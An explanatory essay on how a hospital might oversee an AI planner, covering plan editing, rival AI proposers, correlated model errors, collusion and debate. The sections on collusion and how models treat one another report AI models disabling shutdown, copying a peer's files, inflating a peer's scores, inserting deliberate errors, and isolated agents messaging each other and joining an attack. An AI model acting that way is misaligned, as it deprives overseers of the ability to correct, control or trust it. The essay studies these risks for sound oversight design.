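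### Editing an AI's plan

AI agents can also show users a plan before acting on it. Users of Claude Code seem to take this step fairly seriously, since they rejected its plans far more often than its requests for permission. But Anthropic's figures don't show whether users noticed what was missing from the plans they approved.

Suppose the hospital's AI sends the duty manager an editable plan for Thursday with eleven early discharges and three cancelled operations. She removes one discharge because she knows the patient lives alone and has no one to collect him. She swaps two of the operations because one of those patients has had hers postponed twice. She knows enough about these points to judge them herself, so the right to amend works here as it does for a fully informed overseer.

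She can change other lines but cannot judge them. The plan lists one patient's readmission risk as 12 percent. She is free to keep that patient in, but her only basis for deciding is a figure the AI supplied. If she trusts all such figures, the AI is in effect making the decision, and if she distrusts them all, she will keep people in hospital who could have gone home.

The plan also leaves out the fourteen beds at the sister hospital. A blank line marked "other options" would help a manager who remembers to phone other hospitals. It would help much more if the screen also showed a count of free beds from each hospital's ward system, without passing through the AI. The forty heart referrals are harder to catch because they are unrelated to Thursday's beds, so even a complete plan would not include them.

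When she strikes a discharge, somebody else loses a bed, and the AI has to rework the plan. It might cancel a fourth operation to make room, which she may like even less than the discharge. If the reworked plan takes effect without her review, the AI has made the final decision. The hospital could require the AI to mark every line that changed because of her edit and wait for her approval, though on a busy night she may not have time to read the plan again.

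She could save some of that time by not reviewing every line. She could sensibly leave the exact hour of each discharge to the AI, within limits, if its bias there is known to be small and she has little information of her own. Her time is better spent amending the part of the plan that decides whether to send patients home early or cancel operations. That choice depends mostly on what the hospital values, which she knows at least as well as the AI does.

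## Does a rival proposer help?

The duty manager could amend only the parts of the plan she already knew something about. A second AI with its own access to the hospital's records might supply some of the information she lacks, or at least give her another plan to choose. How much it helps depends largely on its goals and on whether it has information that the hospital's AI does not.

### Two proposers on the discharge line

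In the discharge example, the manager wants 0, the AI wants to send patients home 10 hours earlier, and the fall-back is −4. When the AI is the only proposer, it gets 4. Suppose an independent rival makes its own proposal at the same time, and the manager may take either proposal or the fall-back.

If the rival wants patients to leave ten hours later than the manager does, at −10, it can answer a proposal of 4 with −3.9, which the manager slightly prefers. The AI then does better by proposing 3.8, the rival by answering with −3.7, and so on until both propose 0. Neither gains by moving away from 0, because the manager would take the other's offer. The fall-back also no longer affects the outcome.

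A rival that wants 6 does not change the outcome. The manager will accept at most 4 from either AI, and both AIs prefer 4 to anything closer to 0, so neither has a reason to propose less than the other.

| Rival wants | Outcome |
|---|---|
| (no rival) | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −10 | 0 |

The hospital therefore does best with a rival whose preference is on the opposite side of the manager's from the AI's. The rival's distance from the manager hardly matters, but the hospital does need to know which way the AI leans.

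An opposed rival also helps when the fall-back is 3, a case in which the AI made no proposal when it had no rival. A rival that wants −10 would propose −3. The AI then has to make a counter-offer, and the bidding again ends at 0. But the rival can make its proposal only if it knows that the matter exists.

The hospital could also reward whichever AI the manager chooses, perhaps by giving it more of the work. Two AIs that want 10 and 6 would then keep undercutting each other, from 4 down to 0, since a tiny concession wins the whole reward. In this simple model, even a small reward has this effect.

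The reward goes to the proposal that the manager judges best, so if she cannot see where a proposal lies on the line, an AI can win by making a 4 look like a 0. A plan that leaves out a likely readmission will look better than one that mentions it, and rewarding the better-looking plan gives both AIs a reason to leave such things out.

### Two advisers who know the same facts

The manager's real position is closer to the version of the discharge problem in which only the AI knows when patients will be fit to leave. In that version, a single adviser with a bias of 72 minutes could at best reduce her expected loss to 0.016, which corresponds to a typical miss of three hours.

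*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser. Both advisers know the truth, and one speaks after hearing the other. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker gains nothing over asking only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, she gains by asking both unless an extremist speaks last. If both are extremists, she learns nothing from either.

Listening to a second adviser who leans the same way can leave the manager worse off. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, converted to the 24-hour discharge problem, two advisers have biases of 36 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes in the same direction. The manager's expected loss is 0.025 in the stable outcome they describe, but it could be 0.0083 if she consulted only the less biased adviser.

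In this model, no pair of biased advisers ever reveals everything. The result changes if they report at the same time, without hearing each other. Gilligan and Krehbiel, whose closed-rule model appeared earlier, studied this case in 1989 with two committee members who lean equally far in opposite directions. The chamber believes the two reports if they are consistent. If they conflict, it ignores both and acts as it would have without advice.

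In the hospital, that means discharging everyone at 12 hours whenever the AIs disagree. Each AI dislikes this outcome when the right time is far from 12 hours, so both tell the truth then. The manager therefore learns the right time unless it is between 9.6 and 14.4 hours from now, in which case she learns only that it is in that range. Her expected loss falls from 0.016 to 0.0007, and the lower figure corresponds to a typical error of 37 minutes.

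Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that the loss can fall to zero if the decision-maker responds more cleverly to conflicting reports. Suppose the AI, which wants patients out 72 minutes early, reports 13 hours, and its rival, which wants them out 72 minutes late, reports 15. The manager doesn't know which of them misreported. If the truth is 15, the AI gains from any discharge between 12.6 and 15 hours. If the truth is 13, the rival gains from any discharge between 13 and 15.4. Following either report would reward the AI that made it if it had lied, and splitting the difference would reward whichever one had lied. To deter both, the manager has to choose a time outside both ranges, such as 15.5 hours, which neither AI recommended and which she might find hard to explain to the ward.

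The theory at least suggests the easy precaution of collecting each AI's recommendation before it sees the other's. It also implies that a second adviser could help a great deal, provided the manager handles disagreement in just the right way.

### What people do with conflicting advice

*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2016) tested these predictions on 350 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In each round, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to two advisers. Each adviser sent a number to a decision-maker, who then chose a number. She earned most by matching the computer's number. One adviser earned most if her choice was too high by a fixed amount, and the other if it was too low by the same amount.

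That amount, the bias, was 10 in some sessions and 20 in others. At each level of bias there were three treatments:

- two advisers, with the decision-maker free to choose any number (an open rule);
- two advisers, with the decision-maker allowed only one adviser's proposal or a fixed status quo of 50, while the other adviser could comment (a closed rule);
- one adviser and a free choice.

Participants kept their roles for 30 rounds, and the computer regrouped them at random. Each player's losses grew with the square of the distance from their ideal number. The experimenters paid each person the average from three randomly chosen rounds. Earnings averaged about US$15, including a fee for turning up.

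The table gives the decision-maker's average loss under the open rule, measured as the squared distance between her choice and the true number. Someone who always chose 50 would lose about 833 on average.

| | Bias 10 | Bias 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, predicted | 308 | 608 |
| One adviser, observed | 134 | 383 |
| Two advisers, predicted (Gilligan and Krehbiel) | 53 | 427 |
| Two advisers, predicted (Krishna and Morgan) | 0 | 0 |
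| Two advisers, observed | 94 | 307 |

Decision-makers with a single adviser did much better than the theory predicted. The advisers were more truthful than their interests required, as they usually are in such experiments, and the decision-makers rarely ignored them, so a second adviser had less to add. A second adviser cut the loss by 30 percent at the smaller bias and 20 percent at the larger, but neither difference was statistically significant.

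The experiment had only four independent groups in each treatment, so it could easily have missed a real gain of this size. Still, the gain at a bias of 10 was far smaller than predicted, about 40 points instead of at least 255. The opposed adviser removed most of the systematic error at that bias, reducing the square of the average error from 9.5 to 1.1. The remaining loss came from choices that were too high in some rounds and too low in others. At a bias of 20, the systematic error was small with either one or two advisers.

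Battaglini and colleagues attribute the disappointing result partly to what they call the confusion effect. A decision-maker tends to follow a single recommendation, at least roughly, but when two recommendations conflict, she sometimes ignores both and picks the middle of the range. At a bias of 20, decision-makers with two advisers chose a number between 49 and 51 in 31 percent of the cases in which the true number lay between 40 and 60. They chose the middle significantly more often with two advisers than with one. At a bias of 10, the difference was borderline significant.

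Some of this may have been averaging, though. Decision-makers often chose a number near the average of the two messages, and the advisers exaggerated heavily. At a bias of 20, the adviser who wanted high numbers tended to send 100 whenever the truth was above 30, and the other tended to send 0 whenever it was below 70. A decision-maker who averages 100 and 0 gets 50, the number she would choose if she ignored both messages, so she has learned nothing from the advice.

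Battaglini and colleagues' December 2017 version still reports no significant gain from the second adviser at either bias, and attributes this to confusion. Their conclusion about amendments did change. The 2016 version reported that decision-makers with two advisers did about equally well under the open and closed rules. The article published in 2018 concludes that, at the smaller bias, the open rule's advantage in keeping outcomes from leaning to one side outweighs any advantage the closed rule has in using information. This is a reason to let the manager keep her right to amend when the hospital adds a rival.

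The participants were students guessing numbers, and the advisers could send only another number. Two AIs could also give reasons and point to records that the manager can check. Battaglini and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, by three of the same four researchers, in which the question had more than one dimension and two advisers did lead to better-informed decisions. Still, a hospital should expect some managers to respond to "discharge eleven" and "discharge nobody" by discharging five or six. The hospital could reduce the problem by making the AIs state where they agree and which fact they dispute, so that the manager can look it up.

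### When each AI has its own evidence

Krishna and Morgan assume that both advisers have the same information. Two AIs might have different evidence, for example because one reads the hospital's records and the other reads family doctors' records. A rival can then be useful even if it has the same bias.

Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, in *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, modelled two experts who each have an imperfect estimate of the right action. Each makes a binding proposal, and a principal who knows very little picks one without changing it. If both experts are biased in the same direction, she should always pick the proposal that is less far in that direction.

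Suppose two AIs are both biased toward getting patients out an hour early, and each one's estimate of the right time is typically off by three hours. The manager takes the later of the two proposals. She will therefore pick an AI's proposal mainly when its estimate was the later one, and so probably too late. An AI that anticipates this proposes an even earlier time to compensate. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

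With normally distributed errors, each AI in this example would propose a time 2.7 hours before its own estimate, although it wants patients to leave only one hour early. Competition has made both exaggerate more. The manager still gains, because by taking the later proposal she undoes the extra exaggeration and avoids some of the worst estimates:

| Proposers | Expected loss (squared hours) |
|---|---|
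| One AI, one hour early | 10.0 |
| Two AIs, one leaning an hour early and one an hour late | 8.4 |
| Two AIs, both one hour early | 7.1 |

Here the like-minded pair does better than the opposed pair, which reverses Krishna and Morgan's result. With opposed AIs, the manager would take the same AI's proposal about 89 percent of the time, so the other's evidence would rarely affect what she does. Ambrus and colleagues find that a biased expert can help even when the other expert is unbiased, because the biased one adds evidence.

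The hospital's choice of rival should depend on why it distrusts the AI's proposals. If it suspects that the AI can identify the right answer but slants its proposals, it needs a rival with the opposite bias. If the AI can't tell which answer is right, a rival with different data would help more than one with different aims. In that case, a rival that reads the same files and makes the same mistakes would add little, whatever its aims.

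Ambrus and colleagues also find that a bonus for being chosen makes the experts exaggerate less, which at first helps the principal. Beyond a certain size, the bonus makes them overshoot the right answer in the opposite direction, and she does worse. They assume that the principal knows the experts' biases and picks accordingly. They cite some evidence that experts exaggerate in predictable directions, including a survey in which 55 percent of doctors said that in the previous year they had been more positive about a patient's prognosis than the medical history warranted. This evidence supports the assumption that experts lean the same way, but it doesn't show that competition causes them to.

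### Competition over the quality of proposals

A proposal also includes work, such as the booked transport, packed medicines and follow-up calls that the AI might attach to its discharge plan. This work gives the AI power even over a manager who may amend the plan. Suppose the fall-back is −1 and she values the preparations as much as being three hours closer to her preferred time. She will now accept a discharge up to 4 hours early instead of 1. She can change the 4 to 0, but the transport is booked for the earlier time, so she would lose most of what made the plan attractive.

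*Policy-Development Monopolies* (2018) analyses cases where only one actor, such as a government agency, can draft workable policies. That actor can craft proposals that are good for itself and give few benefits to the people who enact them.

Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Competitive Policy Development*, added competition. Their proposers disagree about direction but share some objectives, and each can invest in the quality of its own proposal. The decision-maker can't transfer that investment to another proposal. With a competitor present, each proposer has to offer her something better to win. She benefits most when the proposers want very different things, because each then works harder to keep the other's plan from passing. In the hospital, an AI that badly wants later discharges would put more effort than one that hardly cares into arranging home visits for the patients who do leave.

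A rival proposer doesn't need to win often to help. In an earlier version of the model, Hirsch and Shotts (2013), in *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship*, found that when competitors are very unequal, one of them almost always wins, yet the decision-maker still benefits from the threat of competition. If a hospital found that managers chose the rival's plan only one time in twenty and switched the rival off to save money, the AI's plans might get worse.

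All this depends on the manager recognising quality. She can confirm that someone has booked the transport, but she may not be able to tell a careful estimate of readmission risk from a careless one set out in a neat table. Where she can't tell, the AIs would compete on presentation.

Competition can also reduce effort. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts who put effort into looking for evidence, and who can hide what they find but can't fake it. If a lone expert reports nothing, the decision-maker suspects he may be hiding something unfavourable, which gives him a reason to look for favourable evidence. If other experts are also looking, their evidence will on average correct some of her mistaken suspicion, so he has less to lose by not searching, and he searches less. She may end up worse informed than with one expert, even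 if the added expert opposes him.

The result relies on each expert's payoff rising linearly with the decision-maker's belief, and it matters only where gathering evidence takes substantial time, effort or money. An AI can read another thousand records with little effort. Requesting a scan or asking a nurse to ring a patient's family takes more, and two competing AIs might each neglect these checks.

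### Rival advisers in government

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that American presidents should hear competing advocates instead of one agreed recommendation. He thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, staff, influence and bargaining skill, the president took part, and there was enough time for argument. He also wanted an official to look after the process, for instance by strengthening a weak side or bringing in a missing view.

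His argument drew on the history of foreign-policy decisions, so it is based on informed judgement rather than a test. The conditions are still a useful checklist for the hospital. A rival that can read only half the records is a weak advocate, and a manager with four minutes per case on a Friday night has little time to hear arguments.

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed panels of outsiders, known as Team B, to study the same secret material on Soviet forces as the agency's analysts and write competing estimates. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, consisted largely of people who already believed that the agency underrated the threat. It forecast that the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the true number.

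The sponsors had meant Team B to offset a bias towards complacency. But an internal CIA review in 1989 concluded that the agency's own forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had overstated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation. By that measure, Team B erred in the same direction as the agency, and by more. Pipes's panel also criticised the agency for assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which may have been fair even though the panel's numbers were wrong. This is a single case, judged with hindsight, but it shows how a well-meaning overseer can choose the wrong rival, because the advice to pick one with the opposite bias assumes that she already knows which way the first adviser errs.

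### Matters that never reach the manager

A rival proposer that sees only the escalated matters cannot undo gatekeeping. If it has access to the sister hospital's records, it can improve the choice about Thursday's full ward by mentioning the fourteen free beds. But it cannot propose anything about the forty heart referrals, because it never sees them. None of the models above deals with this problem, since in all of them both proposers know there is a decision to make.

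To help with the heart referrals, the rival needs access to all 20,000 decisions and the right to bring matters directly to the staff. The computing might be cheap, but the staff have time for only 200 files. If the rival flagged 1 percent of the 19,900 decisions that the AI kept, it would produce 199 files. Reading a rival plan for each of the 100 escalated matters could use up half of the staff's time before they opened any of those new files.

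A rival that had to choose which of several hundred doubtful cases to flag would become a gatekeeper too. An opposed rival would at least omit different cases than the AI does. But suppose the hospital judges both systems by how short they keep the list of urgent referrals. They may disagree sharply about discharge times and give the manager excellent arguments, yet neither has a reason to mention the forty patients waiting for a heart appointment.

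## Can rival AIs be kept independent of each other?

A rival AI might fail to mention the fourteen empty beds for two reasons. It may be so similar to the hospital's AI that it overlooks them too, or it may notice them but not report them because both AIs do better when neither exposes the other. Researchers have measured similarity between models on many kinds of task. The evidence on cooperation is newer and comes mostly from staged experiments.

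### When both AIs miss the same option

Suppose two rival AIs each leave out an important option in 20 percent of the matters they handle. If their omissions are independent, both leave it out in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of matters. If their omissions are positively correlated, the figure rises to p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is each AI's omission rate and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, that comes to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6 percent.

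| Correlation | Both omit the option | Chance that the rival supplies an option the first AI left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Of the 100 matters escalated each week, the manager would miss an important option in 20 with one AI, in 4 after adding a rival whose omissions are independent of the first AI's, and in about 14 if the two AIs' omissions correlate at 0.6.

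Adding more rivals may not help much. A correlation of 0.6 could mean that the AIs behave as one system in 60 percent of matters and independently in the rest. Five of them would then all omit the option 12 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent for five independent AIs. If instead the option's likelihood of being missed varied gradually from matter to matter, all five would omit it about 8 percent of the time.

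### How similar are current models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. The more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

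In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models from other developers, and their measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They tested only multiple-choice questions and did not establish why capable models make similar mistakes.

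In a later study of newer models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges would never raise this above 2.6.

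Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on picking the better of two answers. The models' errors correlated at 0.56 on one set of examples and 0.60 on another, so the 0.6 in the hospital example is realistic, at least for this kind of task.

Mislabelled examples may inflate such figures, because good models will all disagree with a wrong label and be marked as mistaken together. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference for their ten weaker judges, but wrong labels could matter more for models that rarely make mistakes. If two models each erred independently on 5 percent of examples and 3 percent of the labels were wrong, their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33.

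None of these studies counted missing options. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to doing so. Each simulated firm picked one of 20 models at random to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably wrong for the job, so not all of these rejections reflect shared error. Listing the options for a full ward is an open-ended question, and Kohli also cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models give strikingly similar answers to such questions and called this an "artificial hivemind".

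A person might be a more independent rival than a second AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The humans were forecasting different questions, so the comparison is rough.

### Do different developers, training data or instructions help?

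Buying the second AI from another company is the obvious precaution. Three studies compared models that share an origin with models that don't. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate quantities, and *SynthAVE* (2026) had them judge labels for products in online shops. Hossain and colleagues compared three of Google's Gemini models with each other, and compared leading models from different companies.

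| Study | Common origin | Different origin |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 (same model, asked again) | 0.59 (different models) |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 (different families) |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 (same company) | 0.42 (different companies) |

Asking the same model twice is clearly the worst choice. Using a model from a different developer helped in one study and made no difference in another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AIs that write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models. These studies did not vary the training data alone, so they do not show how much a model trained on different text would help a hospital.

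Rewording the instructions did little to make AIs more independent. Hossain and colleagues used two question formats, and judges given the same format were no more alike than those given different ones. In *SynthAVE*, changing the prompt also added little compared with changing the model family. But these prompts were all versions of the same question. Telling the rival to look for whatever the first plan left out is a different task, and it might work better.

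Giving different models the same brief can also make them fail in the same way. If the hospital asks both AIs to find space "within this building", neither is likely to mention the sister hospital, even if they were trained very differently.

A weaker rival may be more useful than a similar one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), although the smaller ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the hospital's AI omits the option 20 percent of the time and a weaker rival omits it 35 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.07. Both would then omit it in 8.3 percent of matters. With an equally able rival and a correlation of 0.6, both would omit it in 13.6 percent. However, the manager would have to read more poor suggestions from the weaker AI.

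The manager should see every serious option that any AI raises, not only the one that most of them support, because a majority vote can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and someone still has to recognise the right one. That is hard with a point of law, but the manager can easily confirm a free bed by phone.

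### Would rival AIs collude?

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that designers can prevent several very capable AIs from acting as one against their overseers, an outcome some researchers have assumed is inevitable. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). AIs can collude more easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, and deal with each other repeatedly. Collusion gets harder when there are many AIs with different histories and opposed objectives, when they have few ways to communicate, and when a single honest report can expose the others. Drexler thinks these conditions are practical, partly because organisations already have good reasons to use competing proposers and independent critics.

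He also recommends giving the AIs separate, one-off questions. Suppose each AI gains 1 point a week as long as neither reports the other's omissions. An AI that reports one gains 5 points at once, but nothing afterwards because the other retaliates. Silence earns more only if the two expect to work together for more than five weeks, so an AI that meets the other only once does better by reporting. The hospital could also raise the reward for a report to 50 points, which would extend the five weeks to almost a year, but this would tempt both AIs to report omissions that don't matter.

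Similarity also makes collusion easier. If ten AIs each had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting a scheme, there would be a 35 percent chance that none of them reported it. If they acted as a single AI in 60 percent of cases and independently in the rest, that chance would rise to 68 percent.

The main objection to Drexler is that AIs much more capable than their overseers would look for an outcome they all prefer to exposing each other. They might well find one that the designers had not thought of. They would not need the same goals, because two AIs with different goals may both prefer dividing control to being switched off. They might not need to exchange messages either, if each could predict how the other reasons.

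This objection is strongest for two copies of the same model, since each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. It is weaker for AIs with directly opposed goals, because whatever one gains the other loses. But two AIs that disagree about discharge times may still both benefit if nobody audits them.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. But the hospital still has to show that its own arrangement prevents collusion. It would have only two AIs, which deal with each other every week and use the same patient records, so it would start with several of the conditions he says make collusion easier.

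### How models have treated one another

Models sometimes favour each other without any plan to do so. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and the markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and Meta's Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. Shared errors can explain this, since a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

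*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that AI models sometimes protect each other from shutdown, which shared errors cannot explain. It tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another AI faced shutdown. The researchers told the models only about their past dealings with the other AI and did not ask them to protect it. All eight showed some protective behaviour, which included putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling the shutdown process and copying the other model's files elsewhere. The rate reached 99 percent in the most extreme case, and models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones.

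In its discussion of the experiments, *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that some models inflated a peer's evaluation scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. This behavior would matter a great deal to an overseer who uses one AI to check another.

The researchers don't know why the models did this. They suggested that the models may be copying the way humans protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). If either is right, separate rewards might not prevent the behaviour, because the models were not protecting their peers for a reward.

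These situations were artificial, and the highest rates come from particular combinations of model and task. A rival commenting on Thursday's bed plan also isn't deciding whether another AI survives. The hospital can keep it that way by not telling the rival whose plan it is reading or that a bad mark could end the other system's contract.

Keeping AIs apart can also fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents all came from one company and many had the same aim, so the incident is weak evidence about Drexler's varied and opposed systems. But it shows that an overseer cannot assume that measures to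 isolate AIs will work.

### What an overseer can check

Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, so the hospital can ask each supplier which model its product uses. The answer may not show whether the products are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

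The hospital can also check how the AIs could communicate. Both need the patient records, and if both can edit them, each can leave notes for the other. The hospital could give the rival a read-only copy, store its proposals elsewhere and record all traffic between the two systems. OpenAI's experience suggests that a diagram of the permitted connections would not be enough.

Rewards depend partly on contracts. If one supplier provides both AIs, it may lose business when one exposes the other. The hospital should also ask what each system's training rewarded, although a supplier may be unwilling or unable to say exactly.

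Similarity is the easiest thing to test. The hospital could collect 200 past cases in which staff know which option mattered, give them to both AIs separately, and count how often each AI omits that option and how often both do. Suppose each AI omits it in 40 cases. If their omissions are independent, both should omit it in about 8 of the same cases. If the correlation is 0.6, both would omit it in about 27. Two hundred cases are enough to distinguish these results, but with 20 cases the expected numbers would be 0.8 and 2.7, and chance could easily hide the difference.

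A test of independence should count shared omissions, not overall agreement. Two independent AIs that each find the option in 80 percent of cases will both succeed or both fail in 68 percent of them, so a high agreement rate may only mean that both usually find the option. The test cases need to stay out of the AIs' training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update.

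This test would miss options that the staff have never thought of. It might also miss collusion, because AIs that recognise a test can behave well during it. To look for favouritism, the hospital could remove an important option from some plans and ask the rival to review them, labelling half as the other AI's work and half as a human planner's. If the rival points out the missing beds much more often in the human's plans than in the AI's, the hospital has a reason not to rely on the rival.

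## Does debate between AIs bring out better options?

Even with two independent AIs, the duty manager may not know which one to believe. If one reports that eleven patients can safely go home a day early and the other reports that three of them can't, she has to settle the dispute with less information than either system has. Debate could help her because it gives each AI a reason to expose flaws in the other's case.

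### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two AIs each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, a person asks two AIs where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Because the AIs raise the passport problem and the express service themselves, the person only has to judge the last point, which neither AI can answer. If the person can rank any two destinations, Alice's only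 safe opening is the best destination, because Bob could answer any other choice with a better one.

Irving and colleagues also worked out which problems debate could, in theory, help a judge settle. A judge with limited time can solve some problems alone, and can check solutions to many more if one AI presents them. With two debaters, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

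For example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, might debate how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. They repeat this until, after about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

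This theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both AIs have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement, and a judge who answers the final small question correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people.

In their first experiment, the judge was a computer program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the game, the judge was right only 74.4 percent of the time.

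### Experiments up to 2024

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate between people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. The judge chose between two answers to a question about the story, relying on the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges heard a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

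In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

| Debaters and judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
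| AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge who hears a single adviser. The lone-adviser result is therefore a reason to worry about the hospital's present arrangement.

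Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could also question the debaters in every round. Judges who had a lone adviser instead could question the adviser too, but this did not protect them from being misled. In 52 percent of the errors with a human adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, a third of the errors came after the judge ended the session too soon, either after one round or just after changing their mind.

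Khan and colleagues tried debates with and without comments from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the comments had no significant effect on accuracy, and that their own preliminary test of judges' questions gave the same result. A judge's question may help most when she already suspects what is missing, in which case she needs the debate less.

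Debate looked weaker once the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Elasky and colleagues summarise the effects as weak or absent. Much of the earlier gain may have come from debaters quoting text that the judge could not read. Sharing hidden information this way would still be useful in a hospital, where a manager cannot see the fourteen free beds from her screen.

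### What newer experiments found

Elasky and colleagues studied a shorter form of debate. One AI writes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the other two, it made no difference.

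The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Most of the gain came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In a small trial with 100 questions, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also found that more turns had no effect on its main measure. A manager short of time could reasonably ask for a one-page critique and skip the rebuttals.

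Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges without hiding a text from them. The judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. For judges who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

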